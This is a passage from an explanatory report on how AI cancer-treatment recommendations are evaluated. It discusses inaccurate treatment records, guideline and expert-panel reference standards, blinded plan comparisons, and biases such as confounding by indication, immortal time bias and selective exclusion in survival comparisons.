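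Insurance claims do contain drug names, but their accuracy varies. *Capturing Chemotherapy and Radiotherapy Dose Among Breast Cancer Patients* (Koric, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared claims from Utah with a registrar's reading of 186 patients' medical charts. The claims identified 89% of the patients who had any chemotherapy but only 68% of those who had paclitaxel, a common breast cancer drug. Electronic records from two Utah health systems alone identified 29% of those who had chemotherapy. All the sources together identified 96%.

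Doses are even harder to establish. Koric and colleagues estimated each patient's total dose by multiplying the number of treatment dates by the dose that guidelines usually recommend. If a doctor gave a frail patient a reduced dose, this estimate would still show the full one. An evaluator who used it as a label would unknowingly score the model against the guideline rather than against what the doctor gave.

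Databases also record different stages of the same treatment. Tumour board minutes record the planned treatment. A prescription shows that a doctor ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. *Factors Associated With Patients Not Receiving Oral Anticancer Drugs* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that 10% to 20% of prescriptions for oral cancer drugs never reach the patient. A claim for chemotherapy shows that a provider billed for at least one dose. Noone and colleagues counted a single claim as treatment, so a patient who stopped after one infusion looks the same as one who finished the course. Completion is harder to establish, and the Utah claims identified only 66% of completed courses of radiotherapy.

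Suppose a tumor board plans six months of chemotherapy, but the patient stops after one dose because of side effects. A model that recommends six months matches the plan and the insurance claim, but not the treatment the patient received. The plan is the fairer comparison for a recommendation, since nobody knew about the side effects when the board made it. But any recorded outcome is the outcome of one dose, so an evaluator would be wrong to credit or blame the six-month plan for it.

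### Accurate records of poor choices

Better databases would fix many of these errors, but they would not show that clinicians chose well. There is plenty of evidence that care often falls short of guidelines.

For *The quality of health care delivered to adults in the United States* (2003), researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas and checked their medical records for the previous two years against 439 indicators of good care for 30 conditions and for prevention. Participants had received 54.9% of the recommended care. According to the AAFP, the American family doctors' association, the figure was 54% for bowel cancer, 68% for coronary artery disease and 11% for alcohol dependence. A more recent study, *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, examined the care of 294 people in 25 homes in 2021. It found 53% adherence to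 recommended care, ranging from 81% for bladder and bowel care to 12% for depression.

The American indicators cover screening and other routine steps as well as treatment decisions, and neither study was mainly about cancer. A reviewer who reads records may also count unrecorded care as care not given. These figures therefore do not mean that clinicians choose the wrong treatment nearly half the time. Still, given these results, an evaluator cannot assume that clinicians are almost always right.

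Clinicians also disagree with one another about the same patient. In the Italian radiotherapy study described earlier, an independent specialist and the tumour board disagreed in 10% of cases. If radiotherapy was either better or worse than no radiotherapy for each patient, one of them was wrong each time, so their average accuracy was at most 95%. This may underestimate clinicians' accuracy, because the specialist saw only a summary and the two options may sometimes have been equally good. The panel in the Bangkok study of Watson also found many of the clinicians' choices unacceptable. None of this research compares one tumour board with another on the same patients, which would measure the variation more directly.

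When patients are treated can also depend on where they live. In *Regional differences in cancer treatment among American Indian and Alaska native peoples*, Elenwa, Erdrich and colleagues (2026) used SEER data on patients diagnosed between 2000 and 2021. Of the women who received treatment for breast cancer, 94% in Alaska started within 60 days of diagnosis, compared with 72% in the Pacific Coast region. They chose 60 days because earlier research linked longer waits to a higher risk of death. They also cite evidence that American Indian and Alaska Native patients are less likely than white patients to receive guideline-recommended care, but have similar cancer survival when they do. This suggests that some of the missing care would have helped, although the patients who received it may already have been fitter.

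Missing registry entries could explain some of the regional gap. SEER notes that when a treatment is missing, its date usually is too. If a registry misses chemotherapy that a woman had before surgery, the surgery becomes her first recorded treatment and she seems to have waited longer than she did. Elenwa and colleagues assume that gaps in the chemotherapy and radiotherapy data are similar across regions. That is doubtful, because Noone and colleagues found that registries differ considerably in how completely they record treatment. But the regional gap is large, at 22 percentage points, and missing entries may well explain only part of it.

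If people in one region get worse care, their recorded treatments are biased labels. A model that recommends prompt, curative treatment for them will disagree with the record more often than elsewhere, so it will score lowest on the patients who would gain most from its advice.

Treatments also go out of date. MAGIC, the stomach cancer trial that Naseri and colleagues cite, appeared in 2006 and showed that adding the three drugs to surgery raised five-year survival from 23% to 36%. A surgeon who operated without chemotherapy in 2000 did not have that result. The record of the operation may be accurate and the decision may have been reasonable at the time, but surgery alone is a bad answer for a model to copy now.

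Practice can also lag behind the evidence. Healy and colleagues note that in several earlier studies of bowel cancer, more than 30% of stage III patients did not receive the chemotherapy that guidelines recommend after surgery. In their own survey, only 15% of patients reported having none. Healy and colleagues take the difference as a sign that care had improved, though people who answer surveys may be healthier than those who don't. In a database that spans such a change, similar patients will have different recorded treatments.

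### Good reasons to depart from a guideline

Clinicians have information that the database lacks. SEER doesn't record performance status, a standard score of how well a patient copes with daily life. Naseri and colleagues call it the strongest single predictor of survival in stomach cancer. They compare a fit 75-year-old, who can tolerate intensive chemotherapy, with a frail 50-year-old, who cannot. Based on age alone, a model would probably favour the younger patient for intensive chemotherapy. Her doctor can see that she struggles to get out of a chair, and would be right to choose a gentler treatment.

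Earlier side effects can also affect the choice of treatment. If a drug has already damaged the nerves in a patient's hands, her doctor may avoid giving her more of it even though the guideline recommends it for her type of tumour. The patient's wishes can decide the treatment too, for example if she would rather have a few good months at home than a longer time in and out of hospital.

Doctors also depart from guidelines for worse reasons. *Physician clinical management strategies and reasoning* lists explanations from earlier research: not knowing the recommendation, disagreeing with it, lacking the means to follow it, finding it hard to change old habits, and treating patients with several illnesses at once, whom guidelines often fit badly. Only the last is about the patient, though a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation may be right.

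An entry of "no chemotherapy" could have any of these causes, since the research file drops the registrars' codes for illness and refusal. Elenwa and colleagues left untreated patients out of their analysis of waiting times because they could not tell whether a patient had declined treatment or the health system had failed to provide it.

Knowing the outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a guideline recommends chemotherapy for 1,000 patients, and 850 have it while 150 do not. After five years, 70% of the treated patients and 40% of the untreated ones are alive. The database would be identical under either of the following two explanations.

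| | The 150 had weak hearts or kidneys | The 150 were as fit as the rest but lived too far from a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without chemotherapy (recorded) | 60 | 60 |
| Alive if they had had chemotherapy (never observed) | 45 | 105 |
| Effect of leaving it out | 15 lives saved | 45 lives lost |

A model that recommends chemotherapy for all 1,000 patients scores 85% in both cases. If chemotherapy was right for the 850 patients who received it, the model is wrong about the other 150 under the first explanation and right about everyone under the second. To tell which explanation is true, an evaluator needs information from outside the table, such as a note of the patient's fitness, the reason for the decision, or a good estimate of what chemotherapy does for patients like these. Researchers can try to adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients, but only for recorded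 differences.

Records can reveal more when doctors treat patients on one side of a numerical cut-off and not on the other. For example, creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail, so the risk of death should rise steadily with its level. But if doctors start intensive treatment at a round number, only patients just above it get the treatment, although the kidneys of patients just below it are in almost the same state. A sudden fall in deaths above the cut-off then suggests that the patients just below it would have benefited too.

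Researchers have found jumps of this kind near round numbers in large patient datasets, and have also found that patients with moderately raised creatinine died more often than those with severely raised creatinine. Nothing in the body changes at a round number, so the most likely explanation is the way doctors use the cut-off. This comparison is most convincing for patients close to a cut-off that doctors follow. The recorded treatment for a patient just below such a cut-off is "none", so a model that recommends treating her is counted as wrong, even though the death rates in the same database suggest that it is right.

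## Are guidelines or expert panels a better standard than the treatment record?

Many researchers avoid the problems of treatment records by scoring models against clinical guidelines or expert opinion. In *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) measured how common this is. They started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 at least nominally concerned treatment. Of these, 303 used guidelines as the reference standard and 399 used human opinion, together 89%. Only 51 used the outcomes of real patients.

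Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines and opinions are stand-ins for outcomes, and that scoring a model against them can never show that it is better than the people who supplied the answers. They also searched for reusable benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases and answers that other researchers can run again, and found 180 about treatment. Of these, 16 used real outcomes, all from observational records rather than trials. They report this as 16 out of 4,609 studies, but most of those studies had nothing to do with treatment, so 16 out of 180 is the fairer figure. A language model sorted the studies by title and abstract before a manual check, so some counts may be slightly off.

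### What agreement with a guideline shows

Professional and public bodies publish clinical guidelines, which are sets of recommendations for a condition, often with decision trees. Many oncologists use the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. According to NCCN's *At a Glance*, 63 panels of volunteer clinicians and researchers write its 88 guidelines. NCCN's *About the Guidelines* describes their purpose as assisting decisions with the best evidence available at the time.

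Unlike a treatment record, a guideline doesn't depend on one hospital's habits or on complete paperwork, and it can incorporate the results of randomised trials. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology 2025 Updates* reports that, after the ESOPEC trial, chemoradiation before surgery for oesophageal cancer lost its "preferred" status and dropped from category 1 to category 2A. A new footnote still supports it for patients whom the trial would probably have excluded. A model scored against the guideline would now lose marks for recommending it to everyone else, and the trial is a good reason for that penalty.

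Most guideline recommendations have weaker support. NCCN reserves category 1 for recommendations with high-level evidence. *Sentinel lymph node mapping in endometrial cancer* explains that category 2A means the evidence is lower-level but the panel agrees that the treatment is appropriate. *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* cites two analyses of common cancers in which category 1 made up 6% of NCCN's treatment recommendations in 2010 and 7% in 2019. *Levels of Evidence Supporting United States Guidelines in Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Treatment* found that 12 of NCCN's 153 recommendations for pancreatic cancer had high-level evidence. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* reports that only about half of the drug uses NCCN recommends had a trial with an appropriate comparison treatment in at least one group of patients.

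Agreement with a guideline therefore shows that a panel of experts considered the treatment acceptable. In a small share of cases, it also shows that strong evidence supports the treatment. It often cannot show that the treatment was the best option for a patient, because guidelines commonly allow several. For example, NCCN accepts two chemotherapy combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, after surgery for stage III colon cancer.

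### Scoring models against guidelines

The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark tests models on 2,005 cancer decisions. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,586 of these from NCCN guidelines and the other 419 from published case reports of bowel cancer. Software that included a language model wrote the guideline items. Each of these items describes a patient at one point in a decision tree, and the model must say what to do next. A fixed program that used no language model graded the answers as correct, partial or incorrect.

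In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on 2,005 guideline items. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2% fully correct, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 15.8%. For 845 items (42.1%), no model gave a fully correct answer. The models had the most trouble when a patient needed to move to another part of the guideline, for instance because breast cancer had spread to her brain. On 77% of those items, no model was fully correct, compared with 22% of the items about choosing between options at a single point in the guideline.

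Two oncologists checked the official answers to 80 of the 845 unsolved items without seeing the models' answers. They agreed that the official answer was wrong in only two cases, so bad answer keys do not explain the low scores. An item could count as unsolved even if models got it partly right. All nine models earned partial credit on 481 of the 845 items, and there were only nine guideline items on which every model was marked "incorrect". Most of the partial answers were still poor, and answers to the unsolved items averaged 0.09 out of 1 for content.

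The scores measure caution more than choice of treatment, because in about 84% of the guideline items the model should have asked for more information before acting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early on about 21% of the guideline items, while the other seven models did so on 4% to 8%. A study that compares models with treatment records could easily miss this problem, because the record usually contains a decision and the evaluator has already assembled the facts.

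For the bowel cancer cases, the correct answer was whatever the patient's doctor gave, so this part of the benchmark still relies on treatment records. These treatments are also unusual, because journals rarely publish reports of routine care. In 66% of these cases, no model matched the doctor's treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that does match has some of an expert's ability to depart from guidelines when a patient needs it, but this holds only if the doctors' departures were good decisions. The two parts of the benchmark also rank models differently. GLM-5 came third on the guideline items but last on the case reports when Zhang and colleagues compared drug classes.

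*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) also found that models struggle to apply guidelines, in this case during conversations. Even the weakest model recognised guideline content 71% of the time, but the best model at adherence, GPT-5, followed guidelines 63% of the time.

An evaluator who uses a guideline as the standard can score clinicians as well as models. A treatment record can't be used to score clinicians, because they match it by definition. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, studied 30 patients who had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer at a German hospital. A surgical oncologist worked out what German guidelines recommended for each patient. ChatGPT, which had access to the guidelines,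 answered three times per case, and the majority answer counted.

ChatGPT agreed fully with the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases (70%), and so did the hospital's tumour board. They were not the same 21 cases:

| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT followed the guideline** | 17 | 4 |
| **ChatGPT departed from it** | 4 | 5 |

If the board had been the reference standard, ChatGPT would have been marked wrong in the four cases where only it followed the guideline. The board may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline in those cases, such as another illness that the written summary left out, so Krollmann and colleagues treat neither the guideline nor the board as an absolute standard. Interpreting a guideline also takes judgement. Of the 14 individual ChatGPT answers with a major departure, six concerned treatment after surgery in situations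 where the guidelines made it optional. Because the study had only 30 patients, the true rate for either ChatGPT or the board could plausibly be from about 52% to 83%.

### Patients whom the documents do not cover

Some benchmarks use drug labels, the documents in which a regulator sets out a drug's approved uses, doses and risks. Kaul and Khurshid point out that labels exist to limit what manufacturers may claim in their marketing. Labels do not cover off-label use, the prescribing of a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved, which accounts for 30% to 80% of prescribing in some fields. Labels can also conflict with guidelines. *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* cites an analysis in which 39% of NCCN's recommendations for newly approved cancer drugs were for unapproved uses. A benchmark based on labels would mark a model wrong for following those recommendations.

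Kaul and Khurshid demonstrate the problem with a published case. A 28-year-old woman went into hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis, inflammation of the pancreas, and her doctors could find no cause. She had an unusual variant of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, so they tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis went away. Kaul and Khurshid turned this into a multiple-choice question about whether ivacaftor would help. They gave the question and the drug's label to Google's Gemini, using the two automatic checks that the developers of the RxQA benchmark apply to their answers.

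Gemini confirmed that the correct answer was "ineffective". Kaul and Khurshid consider "effective, with low certainty" correct, and Gemini chose that answer when also given the case report. It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so the case report did not make it call ivacaftor effective for every patient. The mistake came from treating the drug label as complete. Pharmacists also review RxQA's questions and might have caught the mistake, but a similar benchmark, TreatmentPC, has no such review.

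Their example for guidelines is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who often missed doses of her medicines. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, and the furosemide she took to reduce it was making her potassium deficiency worse. This is a *prescribing cascade*, in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribe another drug to treat it. Her doctor replaced diltiazem, cut the furosemide and reduced the number of pills. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions with citations to guidelines and research, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. ChatGPT for Clinicians did better. It recommended stopping diltiazem because the drug can be dangerous for a weak heart, but it did not identify diltiazem as the cause of the swelling.

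Each example relies on one patient who improved, and nobody knows how she would have done on a different treatment. Kaul and Khurshid partly acknowledge this weakness when they call the science uncertain. Nine hospital stays in the year before ivacaftor make a coincidence less likely but do not rule it out. The two cases show that labels and guidelines can omit evidence that matters for a patient, but not how often this happens.

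### When experts agree with each other

Experts can consider details that no guideline mentions, but they may agree and still be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. Clinicians write the marking criteria, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets them. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marking with clinicians' marking and reported "clinician-level agreement".

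For 5,105 of the marking decisions, the question was whether an answer was factually accurate. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged each one:

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two clinicians disagreed on 1,258 answers and agreed on the other 75.4%. GPT-4.1's verdict matched an individual clinician's 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with clinicians about as often as they agree with each other, but these rates don't measure how often its verdicts are right.

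To find the possible range of accuracy, Kaul and Khurshid assume that all three judges were right whenever they agreed, which they did on 3,380 answers (3,175 + 205), or 66.2%. If GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the rest, its accuracy is 66.2% and the clinicians' is about 88%. If it was right about all the rest, its accuracy is 100% and the clinicians' is 78.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data fit both. The range would be wider if all three judges sometimes made the same mistake. HealthBench covers health questions in general, but the same calculation applies to an expert panel that judges treatment plans, if the panel's opinions are the only evidence of which plans are good.

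A panel may also add less to a guideline than it seems to. Kaul and Khurshid examined the marking criteria in HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench that uses questions from medical professionals, and traced about 86% of the clinical criteria to a guideline or a similar document. Clinicians follow guidelines much less often than that in practice, so Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts defer to official documents when they mark answers. But the experts may agree with the guidelines because the guidelines are right, and much of the shortfall in practice may be care that clinicians forgot or could not provide. In either case, a model that satisfies both a guideline and a panel has not passed two independent tests.

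### Comparing plans blind

An expert who knows that a plan came from a computer may judge it more harshly or more generously, so some researchers show experts the model's plan and the recorded treatment without saying which is which. This also avoids assuming that the recorded treatment was correct.

*CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends treatments for gliomas, a type of brain tumour. A language model such as GPT-5 proposes treatments, and a second model, trained on patients' successive MRI scans, predicts the risk to the patient under each one. Compared with the recorded treatments, the system had an F1-score of only 57.1%. Two medical experts then compared its plan with the recorded one in 40 cases. They judged the two equivalent in 24 cases, preferred CLARITY's plan in 14 and the recorded treatment in two.

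A model can evidently miss many recorded treatments without experts thinking its plans are worse. The evidence that CLARITY's plans were better is weaker. The experts judged from a case description, which may have left out some of the doctor's reasons. CLARITY's prompts also draw on guidelines, so its plans may look more orthodox than ones a doctor had adapted to a particular patient. No patient received treatment on CLARITY's advice. In another blind comparison, the Bangkok panel described earlier rejected more of Watson's choices than of the clinicians'.

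In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for treatment plans for 27 patients at a hospital in Bucharest. Two reviewers scored these plans and the treatments the patients had received, rather than choosing between them, and did not know the source of each. The main reviewer gave the real treatments an average of 4.52 out of 5 and the four models' plans averages between 4.37 and 4.48.

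These scores are too close to the maximum to show much, a problem known as a *ceiling effect*. No plan scored below 3, so a good plan had little room to stand out from an adequate one. With 27 patients, the study could also have detected only a large difference. Popescu and colleagues rightly say that they have not shown the models to be as good as the doctors. The blinding had problems too. The main reviewer is married to the lead researcher, and both reviewers knew that one plan in each set of five was real. An oncologist had to fill in some sections of the real plans afterwards, such as acceptable alternatives, because the clinical notes did not contain them.

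The reviewers' safety warnings are more informative than their average scores. The main reviewer flagged seven plans as potentially unsafe, and the other flagged one. The only plan both flagged was a treatment a patient had received. One case proves little about doctors in general, but an ordinary concordance study would have counted that treatment as the correct answer.

### Why outcome data cannot replace experts

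Kaul and Khurshid want evaluators to rely more on outcomes, especially the results of randomised trials. They discuss the objection that a medical AI has to conform to guidelines before anyone can use it, which is a serious practical point because guidelines influence what insurers pay for as well as what doctors do. They reply that AI should help settle medical controversies instead of repeating the current consensus. They also note that, under American law, following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, although departing from one is not in itself malpractice. A system that sticks to guidelines may therefore give advice that is easy to defend but not the best for the patient. A hospital can reasonably require a model to score well on a test of the guidelines, as long as it does not take the score as proof that the model improves survival.

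Experts are also better than outcome data at catching some dangerous plans, because they can do it without putting a patient at risk. ASCO AI in Oncology (2026), in *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, reports on a study of 35 invented patients who had had surgery for cancer of the womb lining. Experts who did not know which model had written each answer found major safety issues, such as serious over- or undertreatment, in 23% of answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 49% from GPT-5.3 Instant and 54% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers gave the models the full guidelines for 12 of the hardest cases, the number of cases with major safety issues fell from eight to zero for Gemini and from ten to four for Claude, but stayed at five for GPT.

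Outcome data might not reveal such errors even after many patients had received the treatment. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in 20, and the dose kills one in 50 of those who receive it. Among 1,000 patients, 50 would get the dose and one would die from it. Nobody could detect one extra death among the deaths from cancer, but a pharmacist who read the 50 plans would probably stop most of them.

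Experts find it much harder to choose between two reasonable plans, as the many ties in the CLARITY comparison suggest. If 80% of patients survive on one treatment and 75% on another, no expert can see that difference by reading a patient's file. A trial would need about 1,100 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

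## If patients whose treatment matched the model lived longer, does that show the model was right?

Few research teams can run a trial with more than 2,000 patients, but many have records of how thousands of past patients fared. A team can sort these patients by whether their treatment matched the model's recommendation, then compare survival in the two groups. Longer survival among the matched patients can make the model's advice look good.

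Xiang, Fu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system*, studied people aged 65 or over with high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used SEER data to train a model that predicts survival under 12 combinations of surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and took the combination with the highest predicted survival as its recommendation. In a test set of 770 other SEER patients, 34.9% of those whose treatment matched the recommendation were alive after 18 months, compared with 15.8% of those whose treatment did not. They concluded that their approach is valuable for refining treatment.

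A pancreatic cancer study, *Development of PDAC diagnosis and prognosis evaluation models based on machine learning*, reports a median survival of 228 days for patients whose surgery matched the model's recommendation and 187.5 days for those whose surgery did not. *Individualized Analysis of Nipple‐Sparing Mastectomy Versus Modified Radical Mastectomy Using Deep Learning* sorts breast cancer patients in the same way, into groups labelled "Consis" and "Inconsis". Both studies compared survival curves without adjusting for differences between the groups.

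### The comparison in the invented clinic

In the original version of the invented clinic, clinicians gave drug A to 400 of the 500 fit patients and 100 of the 500 frail ones. Suppose a model recommends A for everyone. The matched patients are then the 500 who took A, and the unmatched patients are the 500 who took B.

Of the 500 matched patients, 320 fit and 40 frail ones survived, or 72%. Of the 500 unmatched patients, 70 fit and 200 frail ones survived, or 54%. This 18-point gap favors the model, but if all 1,000 patients took A, only 60% would survive, compared with the 63% who survived under the clinicians' own choices. A hospital that adopted the rule because of the gap would have 30 more deaths in every 1,000 patients.

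A and B are equally good on average, so the whole gap comes from who took which drug. Of the matched patients, 80% were fit, compared with only 20% of the unmatched patients.

This is confounding by indication, which arises only if fitness affects both the choice of drug and survival. If clinicians had chosen by tossing a coin, both groups would have been half fit and half frail, and about 60% of each would have survived. If fit and frail patients given the same drug had been equally likely to survive, the uneven mix would not have affected either group's survival rate.

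The comparison can also rank rules in the wrong order:

| Rule | Matched patients who survive | Unmatched patients who survive | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 72% | 54% | 60% |
| A for fit, B for frail (best rule) | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| B for everyone | 54% | 72% | 60% |
| B for fit, A for frail (worst rule) | 55% | 65% | 55% |

The best rule would save 50 more patients than "A for everyone", but it has a smaller gap. "B for everyone" looks very bad but is just as good as "A for everyone".

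Even a drug that harms every type of patient can have the higher survival rate. Suppose A lowered survival by 5 percentage points compared with B, to 65% for fit patients and 45% for frail ones. With the same prescribing habits, 61% of patients on A would survive, compared with 54% of those on B.

Testing a model on new patients does not remove the problem if they come from the same database. Suppose fitter glioma patients tend to get the most intensive treatment. A model that learns from their records will predict long survival after intensive treatment and recommend it widely. In the test set, the patients who got intensive treatment will again be the fitter ones, so the matched group will live longer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that SEER lacks data on performance status and other illnesses, and that their results may therefore overstate the benefit of aggressive treatment.

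### Confounding in real patients

*Using Clinical Text to Combat Selection Bias in Medical Research* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes a 2015 study of past patients which suggested that men with prostate cancer lived longer after surgery than after radiotherapy. A later randomised trial found no difference. One likely explanation is that doctors had offered surgery mainly to younger or healthier men.

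The bias can also run the other way. When Stanford researchers analysed their own hospital's prostate patients using standard data fields, surgery looked somewhat worse than radiotherapy or monitoring. In the doctors' notes, they then found that the words "bladder" and "urothelial" were associated with both surgery and poor survival. Surgeons were more likely to operate on men who also had bladder cancer, which responds badly to radiation, and these men tended to be older and sicker. Once the researchers adjusted for such words, the results moved closer to the trial's. An evaluator may therefore know that confounding is present without knowing which treatment it favours.

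Both directions appear in a single study of language models. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 the data of 13,614 patients from a Korean registry of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common type of liver cancer. They also gave the models the guidelines from the time of diagnosis and asked for the single best treatment for each patient. The recommendations matched the treatment the patient received in 27% to 33% of cases.

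The table shows *hazard ratios* for ChatGPT-4o. Each ratio is the death rate among matched patients divided by the rate among unmatched ones, so a ratio below 1 means matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Analysis | Early cancer (stage A) | Advanced cancer (stage C) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.63 | 2.27 |
| Adjusted for recorded characteristics | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| Weighted to balance recorded characteristics | 0.85 | 1.51 |

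Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT-4o's advice lived longer in early cancer but died sooner in advanced cancer. Differences in liver function may explain this more simply than the advice helping one group and harming the other. In early cancer, ChatGPT-4o often recommended surgery, while doctors tended to choose a gentler treatment when the liver was weak. The unmatched patients did have lower levels of albumin and platelets, both signs of poorer liver function.

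In advanced cancer, unlike in the other stage, the matched patients were in poorer health than the unmatched. The models mostly recommended drugs or supportive care, but doctors often treated the tumour directly if the patient's liver still worked well, so those patients were unmatched. The matched patients had worse liver function, and the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of them, compared with 24% of the unmatched.

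Adjustment moved both ratios towards 1, as one would expect if confounding had exaggerated them. Some of the remaining association may be real, since surgery can cure early liver cancer. But the registry lacked details such as the tumour's position in the liver, which affects both whether surgeons can operate and how patients fare. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice. They still suggest that language models could help with straightforward early cases. They may be right, but the survival comparison is weak evidence for this because confounding could explain the good result as easily as the bad one.

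### Patients who had to survive to be treated

The groups can differ even if every patient starts out equally fit. Chemotherapy after an operation usually begins several weeks later, so a patient who dies in the meantime never receives it. Counting survival from the operation therefore creates *immortal time bias*, because all these early deaths fall in the "surgery alone" group, while the chemotherapy group's survival includes weeks in which its patients could not have died.

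Suppose 1,000 patients have an operation and chemotherapy afterwards has no effect. In the first eight weeks, 100 patients die. Of the 900 survivors, half start chemotherapy and half do not, and 270 in each group are alive after a year.

| | Patients | Alive after a year | Share alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, then chemotherapy | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| Surgery alone, counted from the operation | 550 | 270 | 49% |
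| Surgery alone, counted from week eight | 450 | 270 | 60% |

A model that recommended chemotherapy for everyone would get an 11-point advantage for its matched patients from a useless drug.

Immortal time bias probably affects Xiang and colleagues' comparison of glioma treatments. After one year, 43.0% of patients who had surgery followed by chemotherapy and radiotherapy were alive, compared with 16.6% of those who had surgery alone. When the researchers compared pairs of patients with similar age, tumour size and other characteristics, the figures barely changed, to 42.9% and 17.5%. Pairing could not have removed the bias, because it matches patients on characteristics they have at the start, and an early death is not one of them. Half of all the SEER patients in the study died within about six months, so many may have died before the later treatment could begin. The extra treatment may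 well help, but this gap cannot show by how much.

A randomised trial avoids the bias because everyone's follow-up starts when the trial assigns the treatment. *Timing of adjuvant chemotherapy initiation and mortality among colon cancer patients* points out that researchers who use past records have to create a common starting point themselves. One way is a *landmark analysis*, which starts follow-up at a fixed time after surgery, leaves out anyone who has died by then, and groups the rest by the treatment they have had so far. The last row of the table above gives the result of a landmark analysis at week eight.

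Such corrections can change the estimated benefit of a treatment. For English patients with stage IV colon cancer, *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* found a smaller benefit from surgery with a landmark analysis and two other corrections than with the uncorrected method. In simulations, the bias was larger for older patients when they were more likely to die early or waited longer for treatment. *Impact of timing of adjuvant chemotherapy initiation on survival for elderly patients*, a Norwegian study of stage III colon cancer, still found a benefit after a landmark correction if chemotherapy began within ten weeks of surgery. Patients who started in weeks 11 to 13 died at about the same rate as those who had surgery alone.

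A landmark does not correct for confounding, however. *Completion of perioperative chemotherapy and tumor regression grade as independent predictors*, a study of stomach cancer, measured survival from 60 days after surgery and found that patients who completed their chemotherapy had a 77% lower death rate, which it interprets as confirmation of a genuine treatment effect. But the five-year survival figures from MAGIC, the stomach cancer trial described earlier, correspond to a death rate only about 30% lower with chemotherapy. Fit patients are more likely to finish chemotherapy, which could explain much of the difference, although the two studies also compared different groups.

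Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis with a one-year landmark, using only patients who were alive a year after treatment began, and the pattern persisted. But many people with advanced liver cancer die within a year, so this check leaves out much of the period when the choice of treatment would matter.

### Patients who are missing from the comparison

Researchers usually leave some patients out of the data, and these exclusions can favour one treatment. Suppose 100 patients have an operation, ten die of complications within days, and 60 are alive after two years. Of 100 similar patients who take a drug instead, 63 are alive after two years, so the drug is slightly better. But if the researchers exclude deaths around the time of surgery, they remove the main harm of surgery from the results. Then 60 of the remaining 90 surgical patients, or 67%, are alive, and the operation seems better.

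Incomplete records are a more common reason for exclusion. *Improving Survival Models in Healthcare by Balancing Imbalanced Cohorts* (2025) started with 2,375 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. It excluded nearly a quarter of them, keeping the 1,799 whose records showed their survival and whether they had chemotherapy after surgery. If patients who died elsewhere were more likely to have gaps in their records, the remaining patients would look healthier than the full group.

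Models also need test results, which not every patient has. Yang and colleagues excluded 2,842 liver cancer patients with missing laboratory data, one of the exclusions that reduced their study from 19,774 patients to 13,614. Xiang and colleagues required laboratory confirmation of each glioma from a tissue sample. A very frail person whose scan shows a brain tumour may never have a biopsy, because the result would not change her care. The study would then exclude her, and its results are weak evidence about patients like her. Requiring test results can also bias a comparison of treatments if surgical patients have a full set of tests before their operation, while other patients have them only if they seem well enough for treatment.

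Referral can have a similar effect. Suppose only specialist centres offer a difficult operation. The patients who have it were well enough to travel and lived through the wait, and the centre may have better nursing and follow-up than a local hospital. If a model recommends the operation, these advantages will count in its favour when an evaluator compares matched patients with unmatched ones.

### HCC-STAR

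HCC-STAR is a language model for liver cancer whose evaluation combines several of these problems. Cui, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, 2026) designed it to read a patient's medical record and produce a risk stage, a ranked list of treatments with reasons, and a survival estimate. They drew on about 30,000 SEER cases, reserving around 2,000 for testing, and also tested the model on 6,668 patients from 12 Chinese hospitals.

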